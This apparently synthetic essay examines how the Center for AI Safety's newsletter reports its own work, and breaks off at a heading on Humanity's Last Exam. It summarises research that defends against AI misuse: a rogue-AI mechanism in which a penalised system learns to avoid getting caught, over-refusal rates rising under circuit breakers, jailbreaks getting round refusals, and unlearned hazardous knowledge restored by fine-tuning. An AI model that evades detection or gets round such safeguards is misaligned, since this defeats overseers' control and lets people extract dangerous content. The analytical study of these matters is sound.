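# How the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter covers its own organization's work

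## The newsletter, its publisher and its regular references to CAIS work

The AI Safety Newsletter gives general readers free news about artificial intelligence and its risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes it. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, founded CAIS after finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs it. CAIS does technical research, supports people who want to work on AI safety and argues for policy. A separate but linked organization, the CAIS Action Fund, lobbies on legislation. CAIS became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. TIME reported that year that more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders had signed it.

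The publisher is therefore one of the organizations that any newsletter on AI safety would have to cover. An own-work story is a story in the newsletter about something that CAIS or Hendrycks made, organized or co-wrote. There is apparently no independent study of these stories, so the issues themselves are the main evidence. Four questions help to tell a candid own-work story from a promotional one:

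1. Does the story tell the reader that CAIS or Hendrycks is behind the work?
2. Does it match the paper, statement or product it describes?
3. Does it state the limits of the work?
4. Do later issues return to the work with corrections, new results or the views of critics?

### History and authorship

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) sent out the first issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023) on 10 April 2023, according to the newsletter's listing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where CAIS reposts its issues. New issues followed about once a week that spring. CAIS published 28 issues in the last nine months of 2023 but only 17 in 2024, or roughly one every three weeks. By the summer of 2026 it was publishing more often again, and the newsletter's archive lists the ten issues from #77 on 21 July to #86 on 24 November 2026 at intervals of exactly two weeks.

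Readership grew quickly and then seems to have levelled off. At the end of 2023, CAIS counted over 7,500 subscribers to its two newsletters combined. A year later, it counted more than 24,000 for the *AI Safety Newsletter* alone. In May 2026 the newsletter's sign-up page listed "over 23,000", though the last two counts may rest on different methods.

The writers have changed several times. Accounts named Akash and Oliver Z posted the first issues on the forum, and the bylines of late 2023 include Corin Katzke. Laura Hiscott signed all twelve issues from #75 to #86, two of them with Alice Blair. Hendrycks has remained throughout these changes, appearing as "Dan H" on forum posts from mid-2023 and under his full name on each of those twelve issues, next to an account for CAIS itself. The bylines show readers that the director of CAIS has a hand in the newsletter, but because his name appears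 above every story, they don't show which ones are about his own work.

### The opening line and the closing links

Ordinary issues have opened with nearly the same line for three and a half years. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* began with "Welcome to the AI Safety Newsletter by the Center for AI Safety", and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) opened *AISN #86* with the same words. The line makes the publisher clear but is less informative about what kind of organization CAIS is. A newcomer could easily take it for a think tank with a mailing list, but CAIS also builds tests for AI models, teaches courses and runs campaigns.

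The endings have varied more. Issue #1 closed with a pointer to "the ML Safety newsletter" for technical research, without saying who published it. By issue #11, in June 2023, the pointer had become a "See also" list of the CAIS website, the CAIS Twitter account and "a technical safety research newsletter". The first two were openly CAIS's own, and so was the third by December at the latest, when CAIS wrote of "our two newsletters". In the notes to the audio edition of issue #71, from April 2026, on Play Podcasts, the pointer reads "our ML Safety Newsletter". The same notes show that the closing segment, a plainer list of "Links" in 2023, had become a digest titled "In Other News", with headings for government, industry and civil society. CAIS has also used the newsletter to recruit, with notices of CAIS jobs near the top of issue #68 in early 2026.

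CAIS sometimes put its own opinion into news stories. After seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, *AI Safety Newsletter #16* called the commitments "timely and technically well-informed" and then added that "The Center for AI Safety supports these commitments". The statement of support is better practice because the reader learns whose view it is, whereas the praise before it is written in the newsletter's ordinary reporting voice.

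### The annual reviews

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has devoted two whole issues of the newsletter to its own work. *AISN #28* (2023) and *AISN #45* (2024) review the organization's year under the headings of research, field-building (support for people and projects in AI safety) and advocacy, and both end by asking for tax-deductible donations. As their titles suggest, they are closer to an annual report for supporters than to journalism.

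CAIS mostly reported its output and recognition. The 2023 review lists 63 research projects on the CAIS compute cluster (a bank of processors that outside researchers use for free), 21 papers from a philosophy fellowship, over 50 major media engagements and Hendrycks's place on a TIME list of influential people in AI. In the 2024 review, CAIS listed several papers with the conference that accepted each one. It also reported meetings with members of Congress and the prize money for a benchmark competition (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring AI models).

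The counts that can be checked against each other agree. CAIS reported 32 papers from the cluster by November 2023, 77 more in 2024, and a running total of 109. The survey results deserve more caution. In 2023, 70% of the labs that responded to CAIS's user survey said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it sped them up considerably. CAIS did not report how many labs responded or mention that people who receive free computing have reason to speak well of it.

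Both reviews include few limits or setbacks. CAIS did record that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored, but the entry mostly lists the bill's supporters and names no opponents. The research section of the 2024 review describes a CAIS paper on "safetywashing", which argues that most benchmarks for language models, even safety benchmarks, largely track a model's general capability. The same section promotes benchmarks that CAIS built, including WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam, but the review doesn't address whether the paper's criticism applies to them.

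The coverage also contains ordinary slips. In the 2023 review, for example, CAIS said it was advising "the UK State Department", which does not exist. Britain's equivalent is the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

### "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks"

CAIS's teaching material is a good first case for the four questions because it is the least contentious thing CAIS makes. The material begins with a paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the lead story of issue #11.

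The newsletter fully attributed the paper to CAIS. In the story's second paragraph, the Center for AI Safety announced that it had released the paper, and the rest of the story is in the first person: "We detail the precise risks", "Our paper recommends". By 2026 the newsletter had moved to the third person for this kind of story. In issue #74, Hiscott introduced the organization's work on AI betrayal with "CAIS recently published a paper". Both forms make the attribution clear, but the first person has the small advantage that a reader who starts in the middle still knows who is talking.

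The story also follows the structure of the paper, which divides the danger into four families:

- Malicious use covers people who deliberately do harm with AI, for example by designing a pathogen or flooding the public with propaganda.
- The AI race is the pressure on companies and armies to cut corners because a rival might get there first.
- Organizational risks are the accidents of careless developers. Here CAIS recommended habits from airports and nuclear power plants, such as internal auditors who report to the board and several layers of defense that cover each other's holes.
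- Rogue AIs are systems that escape human control. The mechanism in the story is mundane. Developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as time spent on an app, and the system pursues the stand-in. If they punish it for breaking the law, it may learn to avoid getting caught. And for a wide range of goals, money and influence are useful first steps.

The story ends with eight proposals, among them stronger legal liability, audits of new models before release, and human control of critical decisions.

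CAIS wrote less about the paper's limits. It conceded that the misuse threats in its examples "have not caused any harm so far" and that autonomous weapons are not always catastrophic. Elsewhere it wrote with more confidence than was warranted in mid-2023. It told readers that ChatGPT "can already provide detailed instructions" for creating a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, without discussing whether the instructions would work or went beyond what a search engine would find, the very points that skeptics of the biological threat disputed. The story includes no critics of the paper and omits the view, common among researchers at the time, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The list of links at the end does recommend another group's taxonomy of AI risks as an "excellent breakdown", which gave readers at least one other way to classify the risks. CAIS's 2023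 review gave the paper a single line and a reference to the Wall Street Journal.

### The textbook and the courses

CAIS later produced a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024). It starts with how modern AI systems work and how their abilities grow with scale. The technical part covers models whose workings nobody can inspect, systems that game their objectives, and inputs that attackers design to fool a model. The book then covers the same sources of risk as the Overview paper and adds material from other disciplines on safety engineering, complex systems theory, rare but extreme events, and collective action problems, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It ends with governance, including international treaties and how widely to share access to advanced AI.

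The newsletter first gave a publication date for the book in its 2023 review, where CAIS said an academic press would publish it "early next year". In the 2024 review, CAIS reported that Taylor & Francis had published it in December 2024, most of a year late, but did not mention the earlier date. CAIS described the book as the first comprehensive textbook on AI safety accessible to people outside machine learning. The only person quoted from outside CAIS was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who called it "an important resource". Bengio is a serious authority, but he had also signed CAIS's 2023 statement, so his endorsement is weaker evidence than an independent review would be.

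In both reviews, CAIS presented the textbook as its own and did not name the author, although the book's official citation lists Hendrycks as sole author.

CAIS taught a free online course from the book and recruited students through the newsletter, among other places. The first session, in the fall of 2024, had 240 participants. In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46* openly advertised a second session, from February to May, which it was "excited to announce" and called "our" course.

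The announcement of 13 October 2026 is less clear. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced "a new introductory course on AI safety" in the subtitle and "a new Coursera course offering a free introduction to AI safety" in the introduction. They did not say who made the course in either place. Coursera is a commercial platform that hosts courses from many institutions, so a reader who went no further could have taken it for an outside product that the newsletter was recommending. The description matches *Introduction to AI Safety*, a free three-module Coursera course advertised on the textbook's website. That course is an abridged and updated version of the book by Hendrycks, who is on the issue's byline.

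### Hendrycks's outside roles

Hendrycks has also advised companies in the industry that the newsletter covers. Elon Musk's AI company xAI made him its safety adviser in July 2023, as Peters and Roth (2023) reported in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*. He took a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI. In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train AI models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quoted him as saying that the new post paid "$12 a year instead of $1", again without equity. He was still advising xAI in July 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released its Grok 4 model without publishing safety tests. Hendrycks denied one of the claims against the company.

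The pay is too low to be much of a concern, but the roles matter for disclosure because the newsletter reports on xAI and its competitors. Issue #14 covered xAI's launch, issue #26 covered one of its releases, and issue #83 covered the safety accord that xAI signed with five other companies. An adviser to one of those companies may judge the others differently, or appear to do so.

CAIS has not hidden the positions, and its website links to press reports on both appointments. *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, a CAIS mailing to political scientists signed by Edson, cited the roles as credentials. It advertised the course that began in November 2025 and introduced Hendrycks as "advisor to xAI and Scale AI". The roles are harder to find in the newsletter. Its 2023 review lists xAI among the bodies CAIS was advising, between the World Economic Forum and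 two foreign ministries, but does not mention that CAIS's director personally held the post. The same review says that CAIS researchers were helping OpenAI and Meta to test their models. The 2024 review came out within weeks of the Scale AI appointment and names neither xAI nor Scale AI.

The third company, Gray Swan AI, drew a more pointed objection. It sells tools for checking AI models for risks and launched publicly in June 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill the CAIS Action Fund had helped draft. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) reported that Hendrycks had co-founded the company. Gorrell argued that its products seemed well placed to supply the audit data the bill would require. CAIS had recommended pre-release audits in issue #11, a year before Gray Swan launched, so the policy was not an afterthought to the business.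 But Hendrycks did stand to gain from the law he was promoting, and he seemed to take the objection seriously. Goldman reported that he said he would sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. In its 2024 review, CAIS recounted the campaign for SB 1047 in detail, including the 4,000 supporters who telephoned the governor's office, but did not mention Gray Swan or the dispute.

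## Public statements and legislation: the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, SB 1047 and the 2026 statement on Anthropic

CAIS has reported on its own campaigns since the newsletter's second month. A reader who mistakes one of these campaigns for an outside event may overestimate how much independent support a cause has. This is more serious than mistaking a CAIS course for another organization's, which does the reader very little harm.

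### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

CAIS released the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It contains no proposed law or estimate of how likely extinction is, so people who disagreed about much else could sign it. The signers included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement's main use was to show governments and the public that prominent researchers and AI executives took the danger seriously.

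The newsletter covered the statement a week later, in the lead story of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. The first sentence of the story says that CAIS wrote the statement.

CAIS was less restrained about what the statement had achieved, calling the signatories "a historic coalition" and crediting them with "establishing" extinction as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can establish that many experts hold an opinion, but not that the opinion is right. CAIS also listed the signatories' professions, from philosophy to climate science, and noted that they came from more than two dozen countries. It left out the company executives, whose signatures were among the most newsworthy and were the ones that made critics suspicious. It also cited "a recent poll" in which 61 percent of Americans believed AI threatens humanity's future, without naming the pollster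 or giving the question.

The story also gives signs that governments were paying attention. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded directly to the statement by sharing it on Twitter and writing that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The other signs came too early to be effects of the statement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that Sunak had pressed AI companies on guardrails at a meeting "last week", and that the White House, whose press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months before, was now calling for research on existential risk in a new strategic plan. The links in *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, from 30 May, already include the same plan and almost certainly the same meeting. CAIS never claimed that the statement caused either one, but a reader who had missed issue #8 could easily have concluded that it did.

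Critics at the time mostly objected that the statement distracted from present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, or that it could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Those worried about capture argued that if AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, governments may trust only a few large companies to build it, and the heads of those companies had signed the statement.

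Both objections were still circulating when Alexander (2026) tried, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, to refute them as explanations for the AI companies' own warnings. His best evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This makes it unlikely that the industry invented the fear for profit, but it doesn't refute either objection. A company can sincerely fear its own product and still lobby for rules that suit it. Whether extinction crowds out other concerns depends on how journalists and legislators spend their time, which a survey of researchers doesn't measure.

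In issue #9, CAIS answered the distraction objection without telling readers that anyone had raised it. It named no critic and did not mention regulatory capture. It quoted the statement's web page on the many "important and urgent risks from AI" and listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization. It also endorsed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group that concentrates on present harms. The first would make developers legally liable for damage their systems cause, such as copyright infringement or help with a chemical weapon. The second would guarantee that a human can override an AI's decision, which guards against both biased systems and systems that pursue their own goals. CAIS had published its support for these ideas the day before and hoped "to build a broad coalition".

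That is a good partial answer, because policies that reduce both kinds of harm weaken the case for choosing between them, but it did not end the argument. In 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, was still making the distraction objection, this time about Anthropic. The institute's *ai company anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* recounts her view that the company had, from its first safety policy, worried too much about possible catastrophes and too little about current technology, including ordinary chatbot errors. Issue #9 covers only the agreement on liability and human override, but people who agree on those policies can evidently still disagree about priorities.

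### The natural selection argument

The second story in issue #9 is about competition between AI developers, and about half of it explains an argument by Hendrycks. The argument starts from evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's proposal that natural selection governs any population whose members differ from each other, pass on their characteristics and spread more successfully if they are fitter. CAIS argued that AI systems meet all these conditions and gave the social media feed as an example. Companies might once have shown posts in chronological order, but they soon tried algorithms that held people's attention for longer, and each generation improved on the last until the feeds became addictive.

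CAIS expected the same process to work against humans more generally. Developers were giving chatbots access to the internet and online banking, and control of robots. Society might prefer AIs that make workers more productive, but competition pushes toward AIs that replace them. AIs that preserve themselves and seek power would also have an evolutionary advantage.

The last step of the argument is weak. Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. In the feed example, companies selected for what held attention. Developers and customers could also select for obedience, as people bred dogs for tameness, and governments could penalize the alternatives. The argument therefore depends on competition being too strong for anyone to choose otherwise. CAIS partly acknowledged this by calling for "proactive governance". But it also called natural selection "unavoidable"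 and said flatly that such selection "will tend to promote AIs that disempower human beings".

The newsletter presented this argument in its own voice. Readers could learn whose it was only from the final sentence, which recommends "the paper and TIME Magazine article by CAIS director Dan Hendrycks" as further reading without identifying them as the source. By contrast, CAIS credited Katja Grace earlier in the same story for her analogy between the AI race and a sprint across thin ice. A week before, in issue #8, it had summarized Bengio's case that AI could go rogue, including a short version of the same evolutionary point, and had attributed it to him almost line by line.

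### SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill that the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harms. In the California legislature, a "sponsor" is an outside organization that backs a bill and often helps write it. The Center for AI Safety put "A New AI Policy Bill in California" first in the title of the newsletter's issue #31, on 21 February 2024, seven months before the governor vetoed the bill.

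By the summer, parts of the technology industry were fighting SB 1047, and CAIS brought the bill up in a story on another subject. *AI Safety Newsletter #38* leads with the Supreme Court decision that overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Without the doctrine, agencies will find it harder to apply old laws to AI. CAIS concluded that lawmakers should write new laws specifically for AI and explicitly give regulators discretion in applying them, and it cited SB 1047 as its only example.

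The issue does not mention that a sister organization of the publisher was co-sponsoring SB 1047, so a new reader would have thought a neutral commentator was recommending the bill. This omission is worse than the late credit to Hendrycks in issue #9 because the passage recommended a course of action to legislators while they were still considering the bill.

SB 1047 was also an odd example because the Chevron doctrine was about federal agencies, and a California law can't give them any powers. A bill before Congress would have fitted the argument better. The most likely explanation is that CAIS was already thinking about SB 1047 and wanted it to pass.

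CAIS did link to the other side. The links at the end of issue #38 include an article on opposition from Meta and the venture capital firm a16z, followed by a reply from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. But disclosure would have taken only half a sentence, and a link to the opposition doesn't replace it.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November 2026 CAIS shifted its focus from the AI industry as a whole to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public. In 2023 the two organizations had at least nominally agreed about extinction risk, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed CAIS's statement on it.

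The 2026 statement is three sentences long and far more pointed. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while racing "to build it first". It says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In a preface, the organizers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race and say they singled out Anthropic because only it presents itself as a safety company. The main charge is therefore hypocrisy, and the text doesn't imply that the rivals are safer. Some signers went further. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, calls Anthropic "the most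 guilty of all the AI companies".

As in 2023, CAIS relied on having a broad group of signers. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they range from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The statement's website displays about 90 names, including two Nobel laureates, three Fields medalists and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Hinton and Bengio are not on that list. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) put the total number of signers at about 430 on the evening of 19 November, and CAIS counted more than 1,000 five days later. Anyone can sign through a form on the website, so the total is weaker evidence of expert opinion than the names at the top.

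Of the three CAIS documents on the statement, the newsletter states CAIS's role most directly. In issue #86, Hiscott and Hendrycks told subscribers that the statement "was led by CAIS". Constantin also reported that CAIS had organized it. The press release, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), announces that CAIS "today joined a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing, as if it were one supporter among many. The website names no organizer. Hendrycks is the last person on its list of signatories, and only the contact addresses, which use CAIS's domain, link the site to CAIS.

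The framing around that disclosure is less neutral. The headline, "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public", does not name the accuser, the newsletter's publisher. In the story, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that the statement "highlighted Anthropic's risk-taking" and introduced its claims with "points out". Writers normally use those verbs for established facts. "Argued" would have been fairer, especially with the director of CAIS on the byline.

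Much of the factual basis for the charges is public and comes from Anthropic itself. The Future of Life Institute cites the company's stock market filing, in which Anthropic discloses that Claude writes over 90% of its code and that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, one of the three charges Constantin found in CAIS's announcement. The statement's claim that it did this "quietly" is harder to defend, because CNN reported the change that month.

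The charge of self-serving lobbying is more open to dispute. In October Politico published a draft AI bill by Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute wrote that experts had "overwhelmingly criticized" it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but perhaps no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. He also writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He credits Anthropic with taking "bold stands", sometimes at substantial cost, but considers its safety culture still inadequate.

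Anthropic argues that it changes the industry by taking part in it. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that careful development can succeed commercially and competitors then have to match it. The company also warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The two sides disagree about what a cautious company achieves by staying at the front. Stopping alone sacrifices influence for little gain in safety if rivals would build the same systems anyway, but if Anthropic's progress spurs them on, its caution may not make up for the extra speed. The statement assumes the second view and offers no argument against the first.

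The Center for AI Safety's newsletter had already given subscribers some of Anthropic's side. In early 2026, *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered the loosened commitments and the reasoning that a developer bound by stricter ones would fall behind without reducing overall risk much. CAIS objected that this creates "a vicious cycle", because looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages still looser commitments. In June, *AISN #75* reported Anthropic's suggestion that developers slow down together to allow time for safety research.

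On 10 November, *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also covered the wider dispute over whether safety advocates should persuade developers to stop advancing AI or try to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Many people would have named Anthropic as the most responsible, so the statement CAIS published eight days later directly attacked the second strategy. CAIS was probably already collecting signatures when issue #85 went out, since getting so many eminent people to sign takes time.

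CAIS also has a history with Anthropic that bears on the lobbying accusation. One of the Future of Life Institute's complaints is that Anthropic refused to back SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, until legislators had removed key provisions. The CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, so CAIS was complaining partly about the treatment of its own bill. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, is among the first five names on the statement's website. These connections don't make the charges false, but they are relevant to how much weight the charges deserve.

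## Research papers and benchmarks: representation engineering, WMDP, circuit breakers and Humanity's Last Exam

CAIS's research papers contain methods and numbers, so the newsletter's stories about them are easier to check than its stories about campaigns. Some of the papers also build on CAIS's 2023 work on representation engineering, which inspired a method for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models and then a defense against misuse called circuit breakers.

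### Representation engineering

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which change as they pass through the model's layers. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns in those numbers that correspond to a concept, such as honesty, and then monitor or alter them. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a network through individual neurons and the connections between them. They doubted that anyone could fully explain a network that way, even in principle, and preferred to start from patterns across many neurons.

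The technique has two parts, reading and control. To read a concept, the researchers show the model many examples that contain more or less of it and ask the model how much each one contains. They record the model's internal activity each time and look for the direction in which it varies. For a behavior such as honesty, they compare the activity when the model carries out the behavior with the activity when it doesn't. To control the model, they alter the activity and see whether the output changes. Control is a useful check on reading, because altering a pattern that merely accompanies honesty may not change how honest the model is. By making a model more honest in this way, Zou and colleagues raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat common falsehoods.

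The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #23* covered the representation engineering paper in October 2023. The story opens with a clear attribution, "The latest paper from the Center for AI Safety and collaborators". It accurately reports, without giving figures, that the method reached the state of the art on a truthfulness benchmark and could steer AI agents away from immoral or power-seeking behavior.

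CAIS explained representation reading less precisely, comparing it to "taking a snapshot of what the AI is thinking". The comparison is easy to follow but leaves out an inference. The researchers see numbers that vary with honesty and conclude that they represent honesty, but the numbers could instead represent something that tends to vary with it, such as tone.

The newsletter also makes the work sound newer and more important than the paper does. It calls the work "a new approach" that "could be a pivotal step". The paper characterizes an "emerging area", cites earlier researchers who had already steered models by editing their activity, and describes its own contribution as an early step. The newsletter story mentions no limitations.

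In the same issue, CAIS looked harder for gaps in other organizations' work. It said that Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to manage risk as models grow more powerful, could reduce the chance of an accidental catastrophe but didn't address the risk that militaries or other influential developers might build dangerous systems on purpose. It also noted that nobody had published an analysis of how well OpenAI's new image-reading model withstood the best automated attacks. Both points are fair. CAIS could have treated its own paper the same way by adding one similar sentence, perhaps that results from 2023 models might not hold for much more capable ones.

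The approach has lasted, and by February 2025 it had its own survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, which describes the same two steps and lists the approach alongside mechanistic interpretability and other ways of explaining models. "Pivotal" therefore looks less exaggerated now than it did in 2023, although a survey is better evidence that researchers took up the idea than that it made AI systems safer.

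### WMDP and machine unlearning

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so the questions cover related material as a proxy, on the assumption that a model that knows this material is more likely to have the dangerous knowledge too. Developers can use the score as a warning or as a target for machine unlearning, which removes knowledge of a chosen subject from a trained model.

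*Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, issue #32 of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) newsletter, led with WMDP in March 2024. CAIS writes in the second sentence that it "partnered with Scale AI" to create the benchmark. It then explains that experts worked out how a model's knowledge might help an attacker before writing any questions, and that at least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

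The story also introduces CUT, an unlearning method inspired by representation engineering. CUT retrains a model to behave like a novice in dangerous subjects while keeping its other abilities. Developers don't have to collect the hazardous information they want to remove, because CUT removes whole topics. CAIS presented this as an advantage, since a collection of hazardous information could leak. But it didn't discuss the drawback for legitimate researchers, who may need a model that knows those topics. The attribution is also slightly weaker here, because CAIS wrote "This paper proposes CUT" without saying whose paper it was, though most readers would have guessed from the paragraphs about WMDP.

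This is the newsletter's most candid story about the limits of CAIS's technical work. CAIS told readers that fine-tuning, a round of further training on new examples, can restore the lost knowledge. It said twice that CUT therefore doesn't protect open-source models, which anyone can retrain. For closed models, it suggested that companies let customers fine-tune first and then apply unlearning again. CAIS was less careful in the story's summary. It wrote there that CUT allows developers "to remove these dangerous capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with its warning that someone can bring them back.

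Both the benchmark and the method changed after the newsletter covered them. Issue #32 reported "more than 4,000" questions and a method called CUT. The current version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), dated 26 November 2026, has 3,668 questions and replaces CUT with RMU, which also works by controlling a model's internal representations. The online copy of the issue still has the old count and name, with no note about either change. The difference in the count is minor, but a reader who searches for later research on CUT will find little unless they know to look for RMU.

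The WMDP benchmark has held up better than the RMU unlearning method. Researchers were still using WMDP in November 2026, when *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compared RMU with a newer unlearning method, UUE, on two small language models. With UUE, the models scored lower than with RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions, as intended, and slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Lower scores on multiple-choice questions still don't show that the knowledge has been permanently removed, so the newsletter's warning about fine-tuning remains relevant.

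CAIS researchers later co-wrote a paper on that problem, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which the newsletter listed among its links in issue #46, *The Transition*, in January 2025. As the title suggests, the paper is about protections that survive attempts to remove them from models anyone can download. Issue #32 had left this work to "future research". But the newsletter mentioned only that a conference had accepted the paper, so readers could not tell that it followed up on a weakness described in an earlier issue.

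Issue #32 also covers "regulatory markets", an idea proposed by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, then a senior policy adviser at OpenAI. The story is longer and far more critical than the one on WMDP. Under the proposal, governments would license private regulators, and AI companies would choose which one to hire. The Center for AI Safety objected that companies would prefer whichever regulator gave the quickest approval. A private regulator would have to do enough to keep its license, but beyond that it would earn more by pleasing its customers.

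CAIS considered two replies to this objection. Governments could set strict targets and withdraw licenses from lax regulators, but they would then need much of the expertise that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. Supporters could also point to finance, where companies choose their own auditors. CAIS answered that investors insist on reputable auditors because they lose money if the accounts are wrong, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had neither bought the product nor invested in it.

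This is a good critique, and it covers the proposal's most obvious defenses. The newsletter scrutinized WMDP much less. A policy proposal naturally invites more argument than a tested method does, but the WMDP story doesn't discuss how well a score on proxy questions predicts the harm a model could help someone do, and the benchmark's value depends on that.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers apply representation engineering to preventing misuse. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a defense that acts on the internal activity behind a harmful answer, whatever form the request takes. The researchers retrain the model on examples of forbidden and acceptable content so that its activity on the forbidden examples no longer resembles the original, while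 its activity on the acceptable ones stays the same. If the method works, a model that starts to produce something harmful can't continue coherently. The researchers also tried RMU's training objective, which pushes activity toward a fixed random pattern, but could not get it to work for this purpose.

The newsletter covered the method in July 2024, in issue #38, *Supreme Court Decision Could Limit Federal Ability to Regulate AI*. The story mentions only "a new paper" and "researchers", without naming them. Hendrycks was one of them, and the paper lists him under both CAIS and his newly launched company, Gray Swan AI. Because a promising defense was good publicity for the company, the omission hid a commercial interest as well as the publisher's own involvement.

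CAIS disclosed affiliations in other issues. In issue #32, it named Clark's and Hadfield's employers in the sentence that introduced them. In issue #46, six months after the circuit breakers story, it described papers as "coauthored by CAIS researchers" even in one-line links. The omission in issue #38 looks more like carelessness than policy, but the effect on readers was the same.

Most of the figures in the story match the paper:

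| Measure | Newsletter | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Llama-3 | 87% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Harmful answers, Mistral | Not given | 87% fewer |
| Harmful actions by AI agents | 83–84% fewer | 83% and 84% fewer in two comparisons |
| General performance | Less than 1% worse | Less than 1% worse in the tests used |
| Refusals in a test of over-caution, Llama-3 | Not given | Up from 2.2% to 6.2% |

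The newsletter seems to have attached the Mistral figure to Llama-3, Meta's model. This error was hardly self-serving, since it made the result look slightly worse than it was. It matters more that the newsletter left out the last row. With circuit breakers, Llama-3 refused almost three times as many requests in a test for needless refusals. The rate was still low, but the increase was a real drawback for users, and readers could not infer it from the phrase "minimal impact on model capabilities".

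The newsletter also gave the percentages without the starting rates. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* reports that in one group of five tests, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3 fell from about 33% to 3%. For Mistral it fell from about 81% to 11%, so a reduction of nearly 90% can still leave a model that complies with one harmful request in nine.

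The circuit breakers paper concentrates on conversations with a single exchange, and its method is only meant to stop a model from producing harmful content. It also reports that protection against a kind of harm depended heavily on how closely the training examples resembled it. The newsletter replaced these specific limits with the general remark that "no single approach is likely to be a perfect, permanent solution". However, CAIS was more restrained in the newsletter, writing that "more work is needed", than the paper was in calling the method "potentially a major step forward". That caution was justified, as Schwinn (2024) reported the same month in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the paper may have overestimated how robust the method is.

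### Humanity's Last Exam

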